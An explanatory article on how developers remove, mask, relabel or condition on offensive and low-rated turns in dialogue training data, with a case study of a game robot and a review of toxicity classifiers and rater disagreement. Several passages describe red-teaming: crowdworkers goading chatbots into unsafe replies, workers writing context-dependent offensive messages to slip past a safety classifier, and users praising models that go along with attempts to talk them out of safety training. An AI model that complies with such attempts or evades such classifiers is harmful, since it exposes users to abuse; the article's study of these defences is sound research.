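# Offensive and low-rated utterances in dialogue training data: removing, relabelling or conditioning on them

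## Dialogue data, ratings and the choices a developer has

A dialogue model is a language model that reads a conversation so far and produces the next turn. Developers train such models on real or specially written conversations, and nearly all collections of these contain turns nobody would want the model to produce, including insults, slurs, answers that miss the question and remarks so odd that raters marked them down. A developer who finds these turns can delete them, replace them with something better, keep them as context without training the model to produce them, train the model to avoid them, or attach a label recording how bad they are. These options have quite different effects because of how a model learns a reply.

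### How a model learns a reply

Each turn in a conversation is an utterance. For training, the developer divides a conversation into a context, which is the turns the model sees, and a target, which is the reply it has to predict. The model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, an account of a Microsoft model that learned from discussions on the forum site Reddit, wrote the probability of a whole reply as the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

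$$p(T \mid S) = \prod_{n=m+1}^{N} p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

Here S is the context, made of tokens x₁ to xₘ, and T is the reply, made of the tokens after that. Training tries to make this number large. In practice it minimises the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum and goes by the name of log-likelihood loss:

$$L = -\sum_{n=m+1}^{N} \log p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

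Suppose a user says something nasty and the reply in the data is "So are you". The model gives "So" a probability of 0.1, then "are" 0.5, then "you" 0.4. The whole reply therefore has a probability of 0.02, and the loss, using natural logarithms, is 3.91. Training adjusts the model's internal weights to raise the three probabilities, say to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5. The reply now has a probability of 0.06, and the loss has dropped to 2.81. The calculation is the same whether a reply is kind or insulting, so training on insults makes the model more likely to produce them.

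A long conversation supplies many context-target pairs. Zhang and colleagues treated each path through a Reddit thread, from the opening post to a final reply, as one training instance. Every turn after the first was a target, with the earlier turns as its context. A slur in the third turn is therefore both a target the model learns to produce and part of the context for the fourth turn.

Developers repeat this process in stages. Pretraining is the first training on a very large corpus, and fine-tuning is further training on a smaller one. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) used a version of Facebook's BlenderBot that was pretrained on 1.5 billion Reddit examples and fine-tuned on four far smaller sets of conversations, which paid crowdworkers had written to display personality, empathy or knowledge. Assistants today go through more steps. *Olmo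 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes open models that were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected material ("midtraining") and on long documents. They then went through post-training, which covers everything done after pretraining to shape behaviour. For these models, it consisted of fine-tuning on example replies, then learning from preference pairs (two replies to the same context, one marked better), then reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and a scoring rule rewards the good ones. Bad utterances can get in at any of these stages.

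### Where the conversations come from

Forum threads and other public exchanges are plentiful and cheap to collect, but people didn't write them to train chatbots. In *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017) ran an automatic detector over four dialogue collections then in common use. It marked 4.50% of a Reddit politics collection as offensive language and a further 2.38% as hate speech. The figures were 3.63% and 0.63% for Twitter, and 2.28% and 0.66% for film dialogue. For technical-support chat about the Ubuntu operating system, they were close to zero after the researchers corrected the detector for treating talk of "killing" a computer process as hate speech. These shares are small, but the collections are very large, and 4.50% of the Reddit set came to more than 900,000 utterances.

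Another, less obvious defect of forums is that replies to offensive comments often agree with them. Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Just Say No*, had crowdworkers annotate 2,000 Reddit threads and found that 42% of human replies to offensive comments agreed with them, compared with 13% of replies to inoffensive ones. They guess that most people who dislike an offensive comment don't reply. Whatever the cause, a model that imitates these threads learns that agreement is a common reply to offensive comments.

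Developers have more control over dialogue data when they commission it, and they sometimes ask for unpleasant lines. Nyberg, Manuvinakurike and Paetzel-Prüsmann (2021), in *Estimating Subjective Crowd-Evaluations as an Additional Objective to Improve Natural Language Generation*, wanted a game-playing robot with moods, and one of the moods they asked crowdworkers to write for was "impatient and provocative". Xu and colleagues went much further in 2020 and paid people to goad chatbots into saying something unsafe. The result was 5,784 dialogues in which about 40% of the utterances were offensive, and a third of the offensive utterances came from the bots. The collection is useful for training a safety classifier, a model that flags offensive utterances, but it would be a very poor source of replies for a chatbot to imitate.

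Logs of people talking to a deployed bot are closer to what the next bot will face, and they often come with ratings. In the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for university chatbots, users rated each conversation from one to five stars, and Amazon's analysts marked hundreds of thousands of exchanges for correctness, coherence and interest (Ram, Prasad and colleagues, *Conversational AI*, 2018). But people are often rude to bots. *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (2019) reports a keyword search that found abuse, most of it sexually explicit, in about 5% of 600,000 conversations, and cites earlier estimates of 11% and 30%. Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that around 30% of the people in the bot's log had either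 tried to trip it up or sent it toxic messages.

Conversations with assistants such as ChatGPT are the newest source. *WildChat* (2024), a collection of real ChatGPT logs, has a higher toxicity rate than the other assistant datasets it was compared with. A commercial moderation tool flagged about 6% of its user turns, and nearly nine in ten of those were sexual. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations that people chose to share by public link, drawn from five assistants. The same tool flagged only 2.9% of user turns and 3.2% of replies. People presumably share the chats they don't mind others seeing. On all five services, conversations with more toxic users also had more toxic replies, with rank correlations between 0.45 and 0.66.

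Some of these collections are filtered for toxicity before developers receive them. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a later WildChat release contains 3.20 million conversations after 1.54 million toxic ones (roughly a third of the full log) were removed.

### Offensive lines and low-rated lines

Most of the turns rated bad in the BlenderBot 3 log were not offensive. Crowdworkers who judged the log for Xu and colleagues in 2023 called 16.9% of the bot's turns bad, but only 1.1% inappropriate. Much more often, the bot had ignored what the person just said (6.4%) or talked nonsense (6.0%), and some turns were off topic or repetitive. The crowdworkers called 33.6% of the human turns bad and 10.3% inappropriate, so most of the offence in this log came from people.

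In *BlenderBot 3* (2022), people talking to the largest version of the bot flagged 1.15% of its turns as off topic or ignoring them and 1.10% as nonsensical or incorrect, but only 0.16% as rude. The feedback form in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) lists nineteen reasons raters can choose for disliking a passage, including that it is toxic, wordy, generic, one-sided or credits the wrong source.

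A low-rated utterance is a reply that raters or users scored badly for any reason, so it may be harmless. An offensive utterance can also fit the conversation very well. "So are you!" stings because it is quick, grammatical and to the point. Two separate scores capture the difference. An offensiveness score, which may come from people or a classifier, measures how rude, insulting or hateful an utterance is. A typicality score is a human rating of how ordinary and expected the utterance is in its situation. Nyberg and colleagues asked raters for both, on separate five-point scales.

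Some replies are offensive only because of what they answer. A list of banned terms would not catch "So are you!", for example, even when it answers an insult. Replies that agree with an offensive comment can be offensive in the same way. In the Reddit threads that Baheti and colleagues studied, annotators marked about 91% of such replies as offensive.

A safety classifier will pass most dull or mistaken replies, because they are safe, while user ratings can favour unsafe ones. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that users in assistant logs tend to praise a model when it goes along with an improper request, and that many of the prompts followed by praise were attempts to talk the model out of its safety training. DialoGPT's makers filtered offensive and dull replies separately, using a list of offensive phrases for the first and, for the second, a rule that dropped replies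 made almost entirely of very common three-word sequences.

### Context and target

The position of a bad utterance in a training example matters as much as its type. Using it as the target teaches the model to say similar things, whereas including it in the context teaches the model what users say.

Pretraining teaches a model to predict every token in a text, while fine-tuning for assistants usually trains it to predict only the assistant's words. The standard practice, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls completion-only masking, sets the loss to zero on all other tokens. The user's turn still influences the model's predictions, but the model isn't trained to write it. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) describes this with two weights between 0 and 1, one for prompt tokens and one for response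 tokens. Standard fine-tuning is (0, 1), and treating all tokens alike, as pretraining does, is (1, 1).

They also found that the standard setting, (0, 1), is rarely the best. Giving the prompt some weight and the response somewhat less than full weight often worked better, and the best weights beat the standard ones by about 6.55% on average across benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. They did not measure offensiveness. If a developer used this approach on a log full of abusive user messages, any weight on the prompt would train the model slightly to write the abuse.

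A chatbot built for small talk faces the problem more directly. Xu and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that when both sides of a conversation play the same role, the human's turns can also serve as targets, and are often good ones. But using them also brings in every insult the humans typed. Training on the human's turns doesn't make sense when one side gives instructions and the other carries them out. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took users' prompts from WildChat and had another model write new answers, so the users' text stays in the context and ChatGPT's original replies never become targets.

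The 2020 paper by Xu and colleagues gives the main reason to keep hostile contexts in the training data. People attack chatbots, and a model trained without examples of attacks doesn't learn how to respond to them. Their models also tended to copy the input, so a model trained without such examples might repeat the insult.

### One exchange under each option

In an example from the same paper, a user swears and calls a man ugly, and the recorded reply is "So are you!" The table shows what that training example becomes under each method. The first three rows follow Xu and colleagues, and the rest apply the other methods to the same exchange.

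| Option | Context | Target | What training does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | Hostile remark | "So are you!" | Makes the insult likelier |
| Removal | Gone | Gone | Nothing |
| Replacement | Hostile remark | An offer to talk about paddleboarding instead | Makes the offer likelier |
| Loss masking | Hostile remark | "So are you!", with its loss set to zero | Nothing on these words, though later turns can depend on them |
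| Negative training | Hostile remark | "So are you!", as an example of what to avoid | Makes the insult less likely |
| Labelling | Hostile remark plus the label Unsafe | "So are you!" | Makes the insult likelier when the label is Unsafe |

Removal, or filtering, means deleting flagged material before training. Xu and colleagues dropped an example if the classifier flagged either the context or the target. In another version, they dropped everything by any author who had more than 12% of their posts flagged.

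Replacement keeps the context and swaps the reply for a safe one, such as a polite evasion or a change of subject. The model then trains on the new reply with the ordinary loss.

Loss masking keeps the utterance in the model's context but does not train the model to produce it. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) label each token as high-risk or low-risk and set the loss on high-risk tokens to zero. If a conversation ends with the masked reply "So are you!", the model learns nothing from that reply, but if someone then writes "Calm down, both of you", the model learns to predict that line with the insult in its context.

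Negative training uses the bad reply as an example of what to avoid. One form is the unlikelihood loss, which Wang and colleagues also try. It replaces −log p with −log(1 − p) for high-risk tokens, so the loss is large when the model gives such a token a high probability. With the probabilities from earlier (0.1, 0.5 and 0.4), "So are you" has an unlikelihood loss of 1.31, and the loss shrinks towards zero as those probabilities fall. A preference pair also trains the model away from the bad reply, but by comparing it with a better one. The developer pairs "So are you!" with the paddleboarding offer, marks the offer as better, and trains the model to favour it. Ettinger and colleagues filtered the preferred replies in their pairs but deliberately left the rejected ones unfiltered, because they thought a wrong answer might make a more useful contrast.

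Labelling, or conditional training, keeps the reply as a training target and adds its score to the input. In Xu and colleagues' version, a classifier judges each reply, and the developer appends the result to the context as a control token, Safe or Unsafe. In deployment, the developer always supplies the Safe token. The same method could use a different score, such as typicality.

Developers can also combine these options. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marks unsafe text with a special token and sets the loss on that token to zero, so the model learns to condition on the label without learning to generate it.

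## A case study: rejected lines kept in a game robot's training data

Developers with little data may be reluctant to delete any of it. Nyberg and colleagues were in that position in 2021, when they trained language models to write lines for a robot that plays a map game. Raters had scored some of the available lines too low for the robot to use, but the researchers trained on them anyway. Raters found the lines from every model more offensive than the human-written ones, but the experiment can't show that the rejected lines were the cause.

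### The robot and its lines

*Can you say more about the location?* (Paetzel and Manuvinakurike, 2019) introduced the game, RDG-Map, as a way to teach people where countries are. One player, the Director, sees a country highlighted on a world map and describes it aloud. The other, the Matcher, tries to find it on a map without names. The pair has ten minutes to find as many countries as possible. In the laboratory version, the Matcher was Neil, a robot head with a face projected onto a mask from inside. A human operator behind a curtain chose Neil's remarks from a panel of buttons. Players also chatted briefly with the robot before and after the game.

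In an earlier web version, some players had found the agent repetitive, and one suggested giving it more responses. Nyberg and colleagues wanted a larger stock of lines, and a robot whose mood would change with the team's score and the player's remarks. Recordings of the game were no help with this, because the agent's side of them came from the buttons. (These recordings, 209 games lasting 34.8 hours, are the corpus that Paetzel, Karkada and Manuvinakurike (2020), in *RDG-Map*, describe. The 2021 training set has the same name but is a separate collection.)

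Crowdworkers wrote 1,512 lines for 61 scenarios from the game and the chat around it. They read a description of the situation and wrote what the robot would say next in one of three moods: excited and encouraging, impatient and provocative, or indifferent. This produced only about eight lines for each combination of scenario and mood.

### How a line came to be rejected

The practice of having one group of crowdworkers write lines and another group judge them came from earlier work at Disney Research. In *Semi-situated Learning of Verbal and Nonverbal Content for Repeated Human-Robot Interaction*, Leite, Pereira and colleagues gave writers a short story that ended where a robot quizmaster had to speak. Three judges then read the same story and either scored the line from 1 to 5 or marked it as nonsensical. The researchers kept a line if at most one judge called it nonsensical and its average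 score was above 2. This eliminated 48 of 680 lines, or 7%. One of them was "That's right", written for a moment when the player had just given a wrong answer. It would have been fine after a correct one. When the researchers read all 48 lines themselves, they thought only 17 were unusable.

Mota, Paetzel and colleagues (2018), in *Expressing Coherent Personality with Incremental Acquisition of Multimodal Behaviors*, used the same approach for a robot with either an optimistic or an impatient personality. They kept lines with a "sufficiently high average rating" but did not give the cutoff. The judges passed 98.2% of the optimistic lines and 96.3% of the impatient ones.

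Paetzel, Kennedy and colleagues did set explicit thresholds in a related experiment, reported in *Incremental Acquisition and Reuse of Multimodal Affective Behaviors in a Conversational Agent*. They showed each of 1,740 lines to 30 judges and discarded a line if more than five judges called it nonsensical or if its average typicality was below 2.66 out of 5. This removed 6.4% of the lines. They had no offensiveness scale, so a rude line could pass if it suited one character and fail for another. When they presented the impatient robot's lines as the optimistic robot's, judges rejected 14.14% of them, compared with 6.55% for the reverse swap.

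Nyberg and colleagues had five crowdworkers score each line from 1 to 5 on separate scales for typicality and offensiveness. Workers could instead mark a line as nonsensical, which counted as a typicality of 0. In another round, five workers judged whether each line sounded excited, frustrated or indifferent, and how strongly. The researchers converted these answers into an affect score from −4 (extremely frustrated) to +4 (extremely excited) and averaged the five ratings on each scale.

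Nyberg and colleagues kept lines with very low typicality or very high offensiveness out of the robot's repertoire but left them in the training data. They did so because they had so little material from the game, and because an offensive line may still be relevant to its context, which a model could learn from. They don't report the cut-offs or how many lines failed them.

In the quizmaster results, about two thirds of the rejected lines were usable, which supports this reasoning. But removing rejected lines would probably have discarded little data, about 100 of the 1,512 lines at the earlier rejection rates of 6% to 7%. It might have removed a larger share of the impatient lines, which failed about twice as often as the rest in Mota and colleagues' data.

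### Six models and two extra tasks

The researchers started from two pretrained models, GPT-2 and DialoGPT, each with about 345 million weights. GPT-2 is a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. DialoGPT has the same architecture but was trained on Reddit discussions. A third variant, which they called the multi-task model, was DialoGPT with two extra training tasks.

They trained one version of each of the three directly on the game lines. They trained a second version first on EmpatheticDialogues, a set of 24,850 conversations in which crowdworkers discussed an experience that had made them feel a given emotion, and then on the game lines. In all six versions, the context was the scenario with the requested mood and the target was the human-written line.

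The multi-task model also had to predict the line's average affect score, using a small additional output layer. Its other extra task was to look at two lines, the real one and a random one from a different scenario, and pick the real one. The errors on all three tasks went into one total, which, leaving out any weights on the terms, is

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{reply}} + L_{\text{affect}} + L_{\text{choice}}$$

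Suppose a line has an affect score of −3 and the model predicts −1. Training reduces this error by adjusting both the extra layer and the network underneath it, which also generates the replies, so the ratings can influence what the model generates. But the affect task only trains the model to recognise frustration, and the reply loss still makes the frustrated line more likely, as it would without the ratings.

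None of the six models was trained on the typicality and offensiveness scores, so a line that all five raters found extremely offensive counted as much as a polite greeting.

### What the raters found

For the evaluation, each model generated five lines in each of three moods for each of six scenarios, three of which had not appeared in training. That made 90 lines per model and 540 in all. Crowdworkers rated these as they had rated the human lines, and also rated how far each line moved the conversation forward. The averages below combine the two versions of each model.

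| Lines written by | Typicality | Offensiveness | Moves conversation forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task DialoGPT | 3.27 | 2.43 | 3.54 |
| DialoGPT | 2.76 | 2.66 | 3.33 |
| GPT-2 | 2.87 | 2.72 | 3.35 |
| Crowdworkers | 3.4 | 1.9 | Not rated |

The multi-task model did best on all three measures, and its typicality did not differ significantly from that of the human lines. Its offensiveness was still half a point higher than theirs, but that gap was about a third smaller than it was for the other two models.

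The multi-task design looks less impressive when the two training routes are considered separately. Among models trained only on the game lines, typicality was much the same with or without the extra tasks. The multi-task model's advantage in typicality came from the other route, where training on EmpatheticDialogues first made the ordinary models' lines much less typical but did not have this effect on the multi-task model. Ordinary DialoGPT trained by this route was in the best group for offensiveness, although it had never trained on a rating. It was also in the worst group for typicality, so a model can become less offensive while becoming worse at fitting the situation.

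It is also unclear which extra task helped, since Nyberg and colleagues never trained a model with just one of the two. They favour the affect task, because the error on the choice task fell much sooner and so had less influence on the rest of training. Their accuracy figures lend this some support. The multi-task model trained only on game lines picked the real line 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, yet its offensiveness averaged 2.4. The multi-task model's lines were also more excited and encouraging on average, which may be why they were less offensive.

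The line that raters found most offensive began "I hope this game will be your last" and went on "because it will be your last game for a very long time". Nyberg and colleagues note that a player might take this as a threat to their life. It reads more like a badly worded taunt. The researchers checked the output by hand and found no slurs or explicitly derogatory statements. Other lines with high scores accused the player of being lazy or bad at the game, which roughly fits the impatient, provocative character intended for the robot.

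An average of 2.43 is also milder than it may sound. Raters gave an offensiveness score of 2.2 to a multi-task model's line for a farewell scenario, "You did so well, you did so so well!", but only 1.6 to a human's curt "I've got to go. Goodbye." Some raters may have read the praise as sarcasm. Nyberg and colleagues also had to discard ratings from workers who answered at random.

### Whether the rejected lines were to blame

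All six models were trained on the rejected lines, so there is no model trained without them for comparison. It is therefore unclear from the results whether the lines made the models much more offensive or had hardly any effect.

The offensive output could instead come from pretraining. GPT-2 and DialoGPT were both trained on large amounts of internet text before they were fine-tuned on the game's dialogue, and Nyberg and colleagues cite earlier reports that such models produce offensive content. Fine-tuning on a few hundred or even a thousand polite lines may not prevent that.

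The requested moods also matter, but they alone don't explain why the generated lines were more offensive than the human ones. A third of the generated lines were supposed to be impatient and provocative, but the human writers had worked to the same three moods. Lines from all six models were significantly more offensive than the human lines, even though the affect ratings for five of the models were not significantly different from those of the human lines.

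Rough arithmetic suggests the rejected lines don't fully explain it either. If the robot's designers rejected 7% of the lines, as in the quizmaster project, and those lines all had the maximum offensiveness of 5 while the rest averaged 1.9, the whole training set would average 0.93 × 1.9 + 0.07 × 5, or about 2.12. A model that reproduced this mixture faithfully would have the same average, well below the best model's 2.43. To reach 2.43, about 17% of the lines would have to be rejects with the maximum score. If the human average of 1.9 already includes the rejected lines, copying them in proportion explains none of the gap.

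Removing the rejected lines probably wouldn't have been enough to bring the models down to the human level, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The 2021 rejection rate may have been higher than 7%, because lines could by then be rejected for offensiveness as well as oddness. Models also don't always produce a type of line at the same rate as it appears in their training data. The human average may also cover different scenarios from the six in the test.

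### The experiment that would settle it

Nyberg and colleagues proposed two remedies and tested neither. One was to remove the rejected lines. The other was to put the typicality or offensiveness score into the model's input, which might improve the output and might also let a developer choose how typical or offensive it should be. Both would be easy to compare on the same data:

| Version | Training lines | Input | Purpose |
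|---|---|---|---|
| Original | All 1,512 | Scenario and mood | Baseline |
| Removal | Accepted lines only | Scenario and mood | Effect of deleting the rejects |
| Random removal | All lines except an equal number of accepted ones | Scenario and mood | Effect of having less data |
| Labels | All 1,512 | Scenario, mood and both scores | Effect of conditioning |
| Shuffled labels | All 1,512 | Scenario, mood and scores from other lines | Check that the scores themselves matter |

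The lines removed at random should come from the same scenarios and moods as the rejected ones. Otherwise, a model could become less offensive just because it had seen fewer impatient lines. The labelled model should write each reply several times, with low and high scores requested, to show whether the labels affect its output. Nyberg and colleagues put the requested mood in the input but left open how much it influenced the output. Separating the effects of the two extra tasks would require training every version with neither task, with each one alone, and with both.

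Human raters would have to do the scoring. Nyberg and colleagues also computed BLEU, an automatic measure of how closely a generated line matches the wording of human ones. BLEU correlated weakly with typicality (0.137) and not at all with offensiveness. They remark that an exclamation mark can be enough to change how offensive a line seems.

The test would also need more lines than the original study had. Offensiveness scores for the multi-task model's lines had a standard deviation of about 0.6. With 90 lines per model, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 at the 5% significance level. In the arithmetic above, removing the rejects lowers the average by at most 0.22, so a study of the original size could easily miss the effect. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 565 lines per model, and somewhat more if lines from the same scenario tend to score similarly.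 The offensiveness and typicality ratings for 565 lines would cost about $85 at the original rate of $0.15 per worker for a batch of five lines.

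## How far offensiveness and typicality scores can be trusted

Nyberg and colleagues could pay people to score every line because their dataset was small. A developer with millions of utterances has to score nearly all of them automatically, usually with a classifier trained on a much smaller set of human ratings. The raters disagree and make mistakes, and the classifier learns their biases and adds errors of its own. The result depends on how good the scores are, whether the developer deletes, masks or labels the flagged utterances.

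### How scores are made

Human ratings depend on the question raters are asked. Nyberg and colleagues used a five-point scale of offensiveness, while Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, asked whether a message would be "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". Some teasing between teammates might fail that test but score only 2 out of 5 for offensiveness.

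The simplest automatic method is a word list, which flags any utterance containing a listed word or phrase but misses many offensive ones. In 2020, Xu and colleagues compared a word list with a trained classifier. On replies that people had written on Reddit, the word list flagged 8.8% and the classifier 16.5%. On replies from DialoGPT, whose makers had filtered its training data with a list of offensive phrases, the word list flagged 0.1% and the classifier about a fifth. Baheti and colleagues used human labels instead and found listed terms in only 3% of the DialoGPT replies that annotators considered offensive, compared with 40% for GPT-3 (a much larger OpenAI model) and 66% for Reddit users.

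A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and gives new text a score, usually between 0 and 1. The best-known one is Perspective API, a free service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied it, including 29 that used it to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data.

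A Perspective score of 0.7 reflects the classifier's confidence, not the percentage of people who would object or how severe the text is. The developer has to choose a threshold above which text counts as offensive, and Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often didn't report the one they chose.

Developers can also use a language model to judge utterances, with a prompt that describes what counts as offensive. Changing the definition takes minutes and requires no new round of labelling, but two developers with different prompts may get different scores for the same utterance.

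### When raters disagree

Five crowdworkers labelled each thread in ToxiChat, Baheti and colleagues' corpus of Reddit threads with added chatbot replies. Any two of them agreed about whether an utterance was offensive 82.8% of the time. That sounds high, but most utterances were inoffensive, so two people would often agree by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

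Here Dₒ is how often raters disagree and Dₑ is how often they would disagree by chance. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree at chance level. In ToxiChat, alpha was 0.42, so the raters disagreed a little over half as often as they would by chance. That alpha is within the usual range for crowdsourced toxicity labels, which Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023) put at 0.4 to 0.6 in *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone*. Agreement in ToxiChat was lower for chatbot replies (0.32) than for human ones (0.45), probably because more of the chatbot replies were incoherent.

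When raters disagree, a line's label depends heavily on the rule for combining their answers. Suppose a third of all possible raters would call a line offensive, and a developer asks five of them at random. If the line counts as offensive when at least three say so, it has a 21% chance of getting that label. If two are enough, which was the rule for ToxiChat, the chance rises to 54%.

Using more raters makes the result more stable but doesn't remove the disagreement. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States judge the final chatbot reply in each of 350 conversations, then discarded 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast. Of the remaining 36,400 ratings, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The researchers also had a safety expert label every conversation, and the expert label differed from the crowd's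 majority verdict in 34% of them. In 30% of conversations, only the expert label was "unsafe", and in 4%, only the crowd's verdict was.

The crowd may not have missed 30% of the problems. The experts came from the team that writes the rating guidelines, so their labels may be closer to company policy than to what most people find offensive. The questions covered misinformation, political opinions and product endorsements as well as hateful or harmful content, and the people who had these conversations were trying to provoke the chatbot, so disagreement about plain rudeness in everyday chat could be lower.

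### Who the raters are

Some of the disagreement reflects raters' beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts and then answered questions about their attitudes. For posts with anti-Black content, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs gave lower offensiveness ratings (a correlation of −0.51). People who thought hate speech does more harm gave higher ratings (0.45), and conservatives gave lower ratings than liberals (−0.37).

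Race made less difference than these attitudes. Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85 out of 5, and white raters gave them 3.59. A developer who balances rater pools by race alone could therefore still get quite different scores from each pool. In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, racist beliefs had a weaker effect in the same direction.

A classifier that learns from these ratings can reproduce one group's view. Sap and colleagues found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings from people who scored high on racist beliefs than to those from people who scored low. An average rating or a single label for each line hides these differences between raters. Keeping the individual ratings would at least let a developer see which lines people disagree about.

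### False alarms on African American English

Classifiers flag African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, more often than standard American English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets. They then ran each classifier on tweets from two groups of people, one whose language resembled that of mostly Black neighbourhoods and one whose language resembled that of mostly white neighbourhoods. One classifier marked 17.3% of the first group's tweets and 6.5% of the second group's as offensive. Another marked 17.8% of the first group's and 8.0% of the second group's as abusive.

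These rates cover all flagged tweets, not just false alarms, because nobody had checked which tweets were offensive. One group might use more of the words that the classifiers had learned to flag, so Davidson and colleagues compared tweets from both groups that contained the same word. The gap usually shrank but did not disappear.

*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) reports that hate speech classifiers often flag harmless text in African American English. It traces these false alarms to the training labels, because annotators tended to see the dialect itself as toxic, and models can amplify that tendency. Sap and colleagues likewise found that more conservative raters were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic. Xia and colleagues substantially reduced the false alarms, with little loss of accuracy, by training a classifier to detect toxicity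 while discouraging it from relying on signs of the dialect.

In its own early tests, Jigsaw found that Perspective also gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Abusive text can score too low, depending on the language. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

### Offence that depends on context

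Perspective scores text without the conversation around it, so it can miss replies that are harmful only in context. Dinan and colleagues give the example of "Yes, you should definitely do it!" as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?"

To test a classifier, researchers paid crowdworkers to write offensive messages that it would mark as safe. At first, the workers wrote single messages and scored an average of 4.56 points out of 5 for fooling it. After two rounds of retraining on the messages that had got through, the average fell to 1.6. The researchers then retrained the classifier once more and showed the workers part of a conversation to continue, and the average rose to 2.89. Only 1.6% of the offensive replies in this last round contained profanity. One reply, to a person who had just mentioned working at a gas station, was "i need to follow my dream to not work in a gas station".

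The usual measure of a classifier's performance here is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged utterances that are offensive) with recall (the share of offensive utterances that it flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Dinan and colleagues tested classifiers on conversational attacks using F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. One classifier scored 59.0 when it saw only the final message and 66.4 when it also saw the earlier turns. A much simpler classifier got worse with the extra text, falling from 37.1 to 23.6.

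Ordinary conversation has the same problem, even without deliberate attacks. Baheti and colleagues found a tendency to agree with offensive comments both in ToxiChat and in an automatic analysis of 5 million threads. In the larger analysis, Reddit users were about three times as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. DialoGPT and GPT-3 were almost twice as likely to do so. A reply that agrees can be as short as "I know, right?", which no classifier could sensibly flag without seeing what came before it.

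Baheti and colleagues trained a classifier on whole threads. Its F1 for offensiveness was 71 overall but only 49 on DialoGPT's replies. A developer who tests a classifier only on human text could therefore badly overestimate its accuracy on a chatbot's replies.

Training a safety classifier on attacks against chatbots helps it detect unsafe utterances in similar attacks. Xu and colleagues' standard safety classifier had an F1 of 61.0 for unsafe utterances in adversarial dialogue. After they added their own collection of such dialogues to the training data, a larger classifier reached 80.8. Most of the improvement came from the new examples rather than from the classifier's size or its use of context. A classifier of the larger size scored 60.7 without the new data, and a version trained with the new data on single turns still scored 78.3. The test dialogues came from the same collection as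 the training dialogues, so the gain would probably be smaller against new kinds of attack.

### What small error rates do to a large corpus

A classifier that sounds accurate can be wrong about most of what it flags. If 4% of a million utterances are offensive, a classifier that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 32,000 offensive utterances and 48,000 inoffensive ones.

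| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 32,000 | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Inoffensive | 48,000 | 912,000 | 960,000 |
| Total | 80,000 | 920,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 80,000 utterances, and only 40% of them are offensive. Deleting them all would reduce the offensive share of the corpus from 4% to about 0.9%, leaving 8,000 offensive utterances, but it would also remove 48,000 harmless ones. If the developer labelled the flagged utterances instead, 60% of those marked Unsafe would be harmless.

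The problem is that inoffensive utterances are much more common than offensive ones. If half the corpus were offensive, 94% of the utterances the same classifier flagged would be offensive. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset that was half toxic, a mix unlike that of a typical dialogue corpus. F1 also depends on the proportion of offensive utterances. The classifier in the example would have an F1 of 85 on Xu and colleagues' adversarial test set, where 36% of utterances were offensive, but 53 on the million-utterance corpus.

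Flag rates can be misleading for the same reason. The classifier flags 8% of the utterances in the corpus, but only 4% are offensive. When researchers report how much of a collection is offensive using only an automatic detector, the true figure could be considerably lower or higher.

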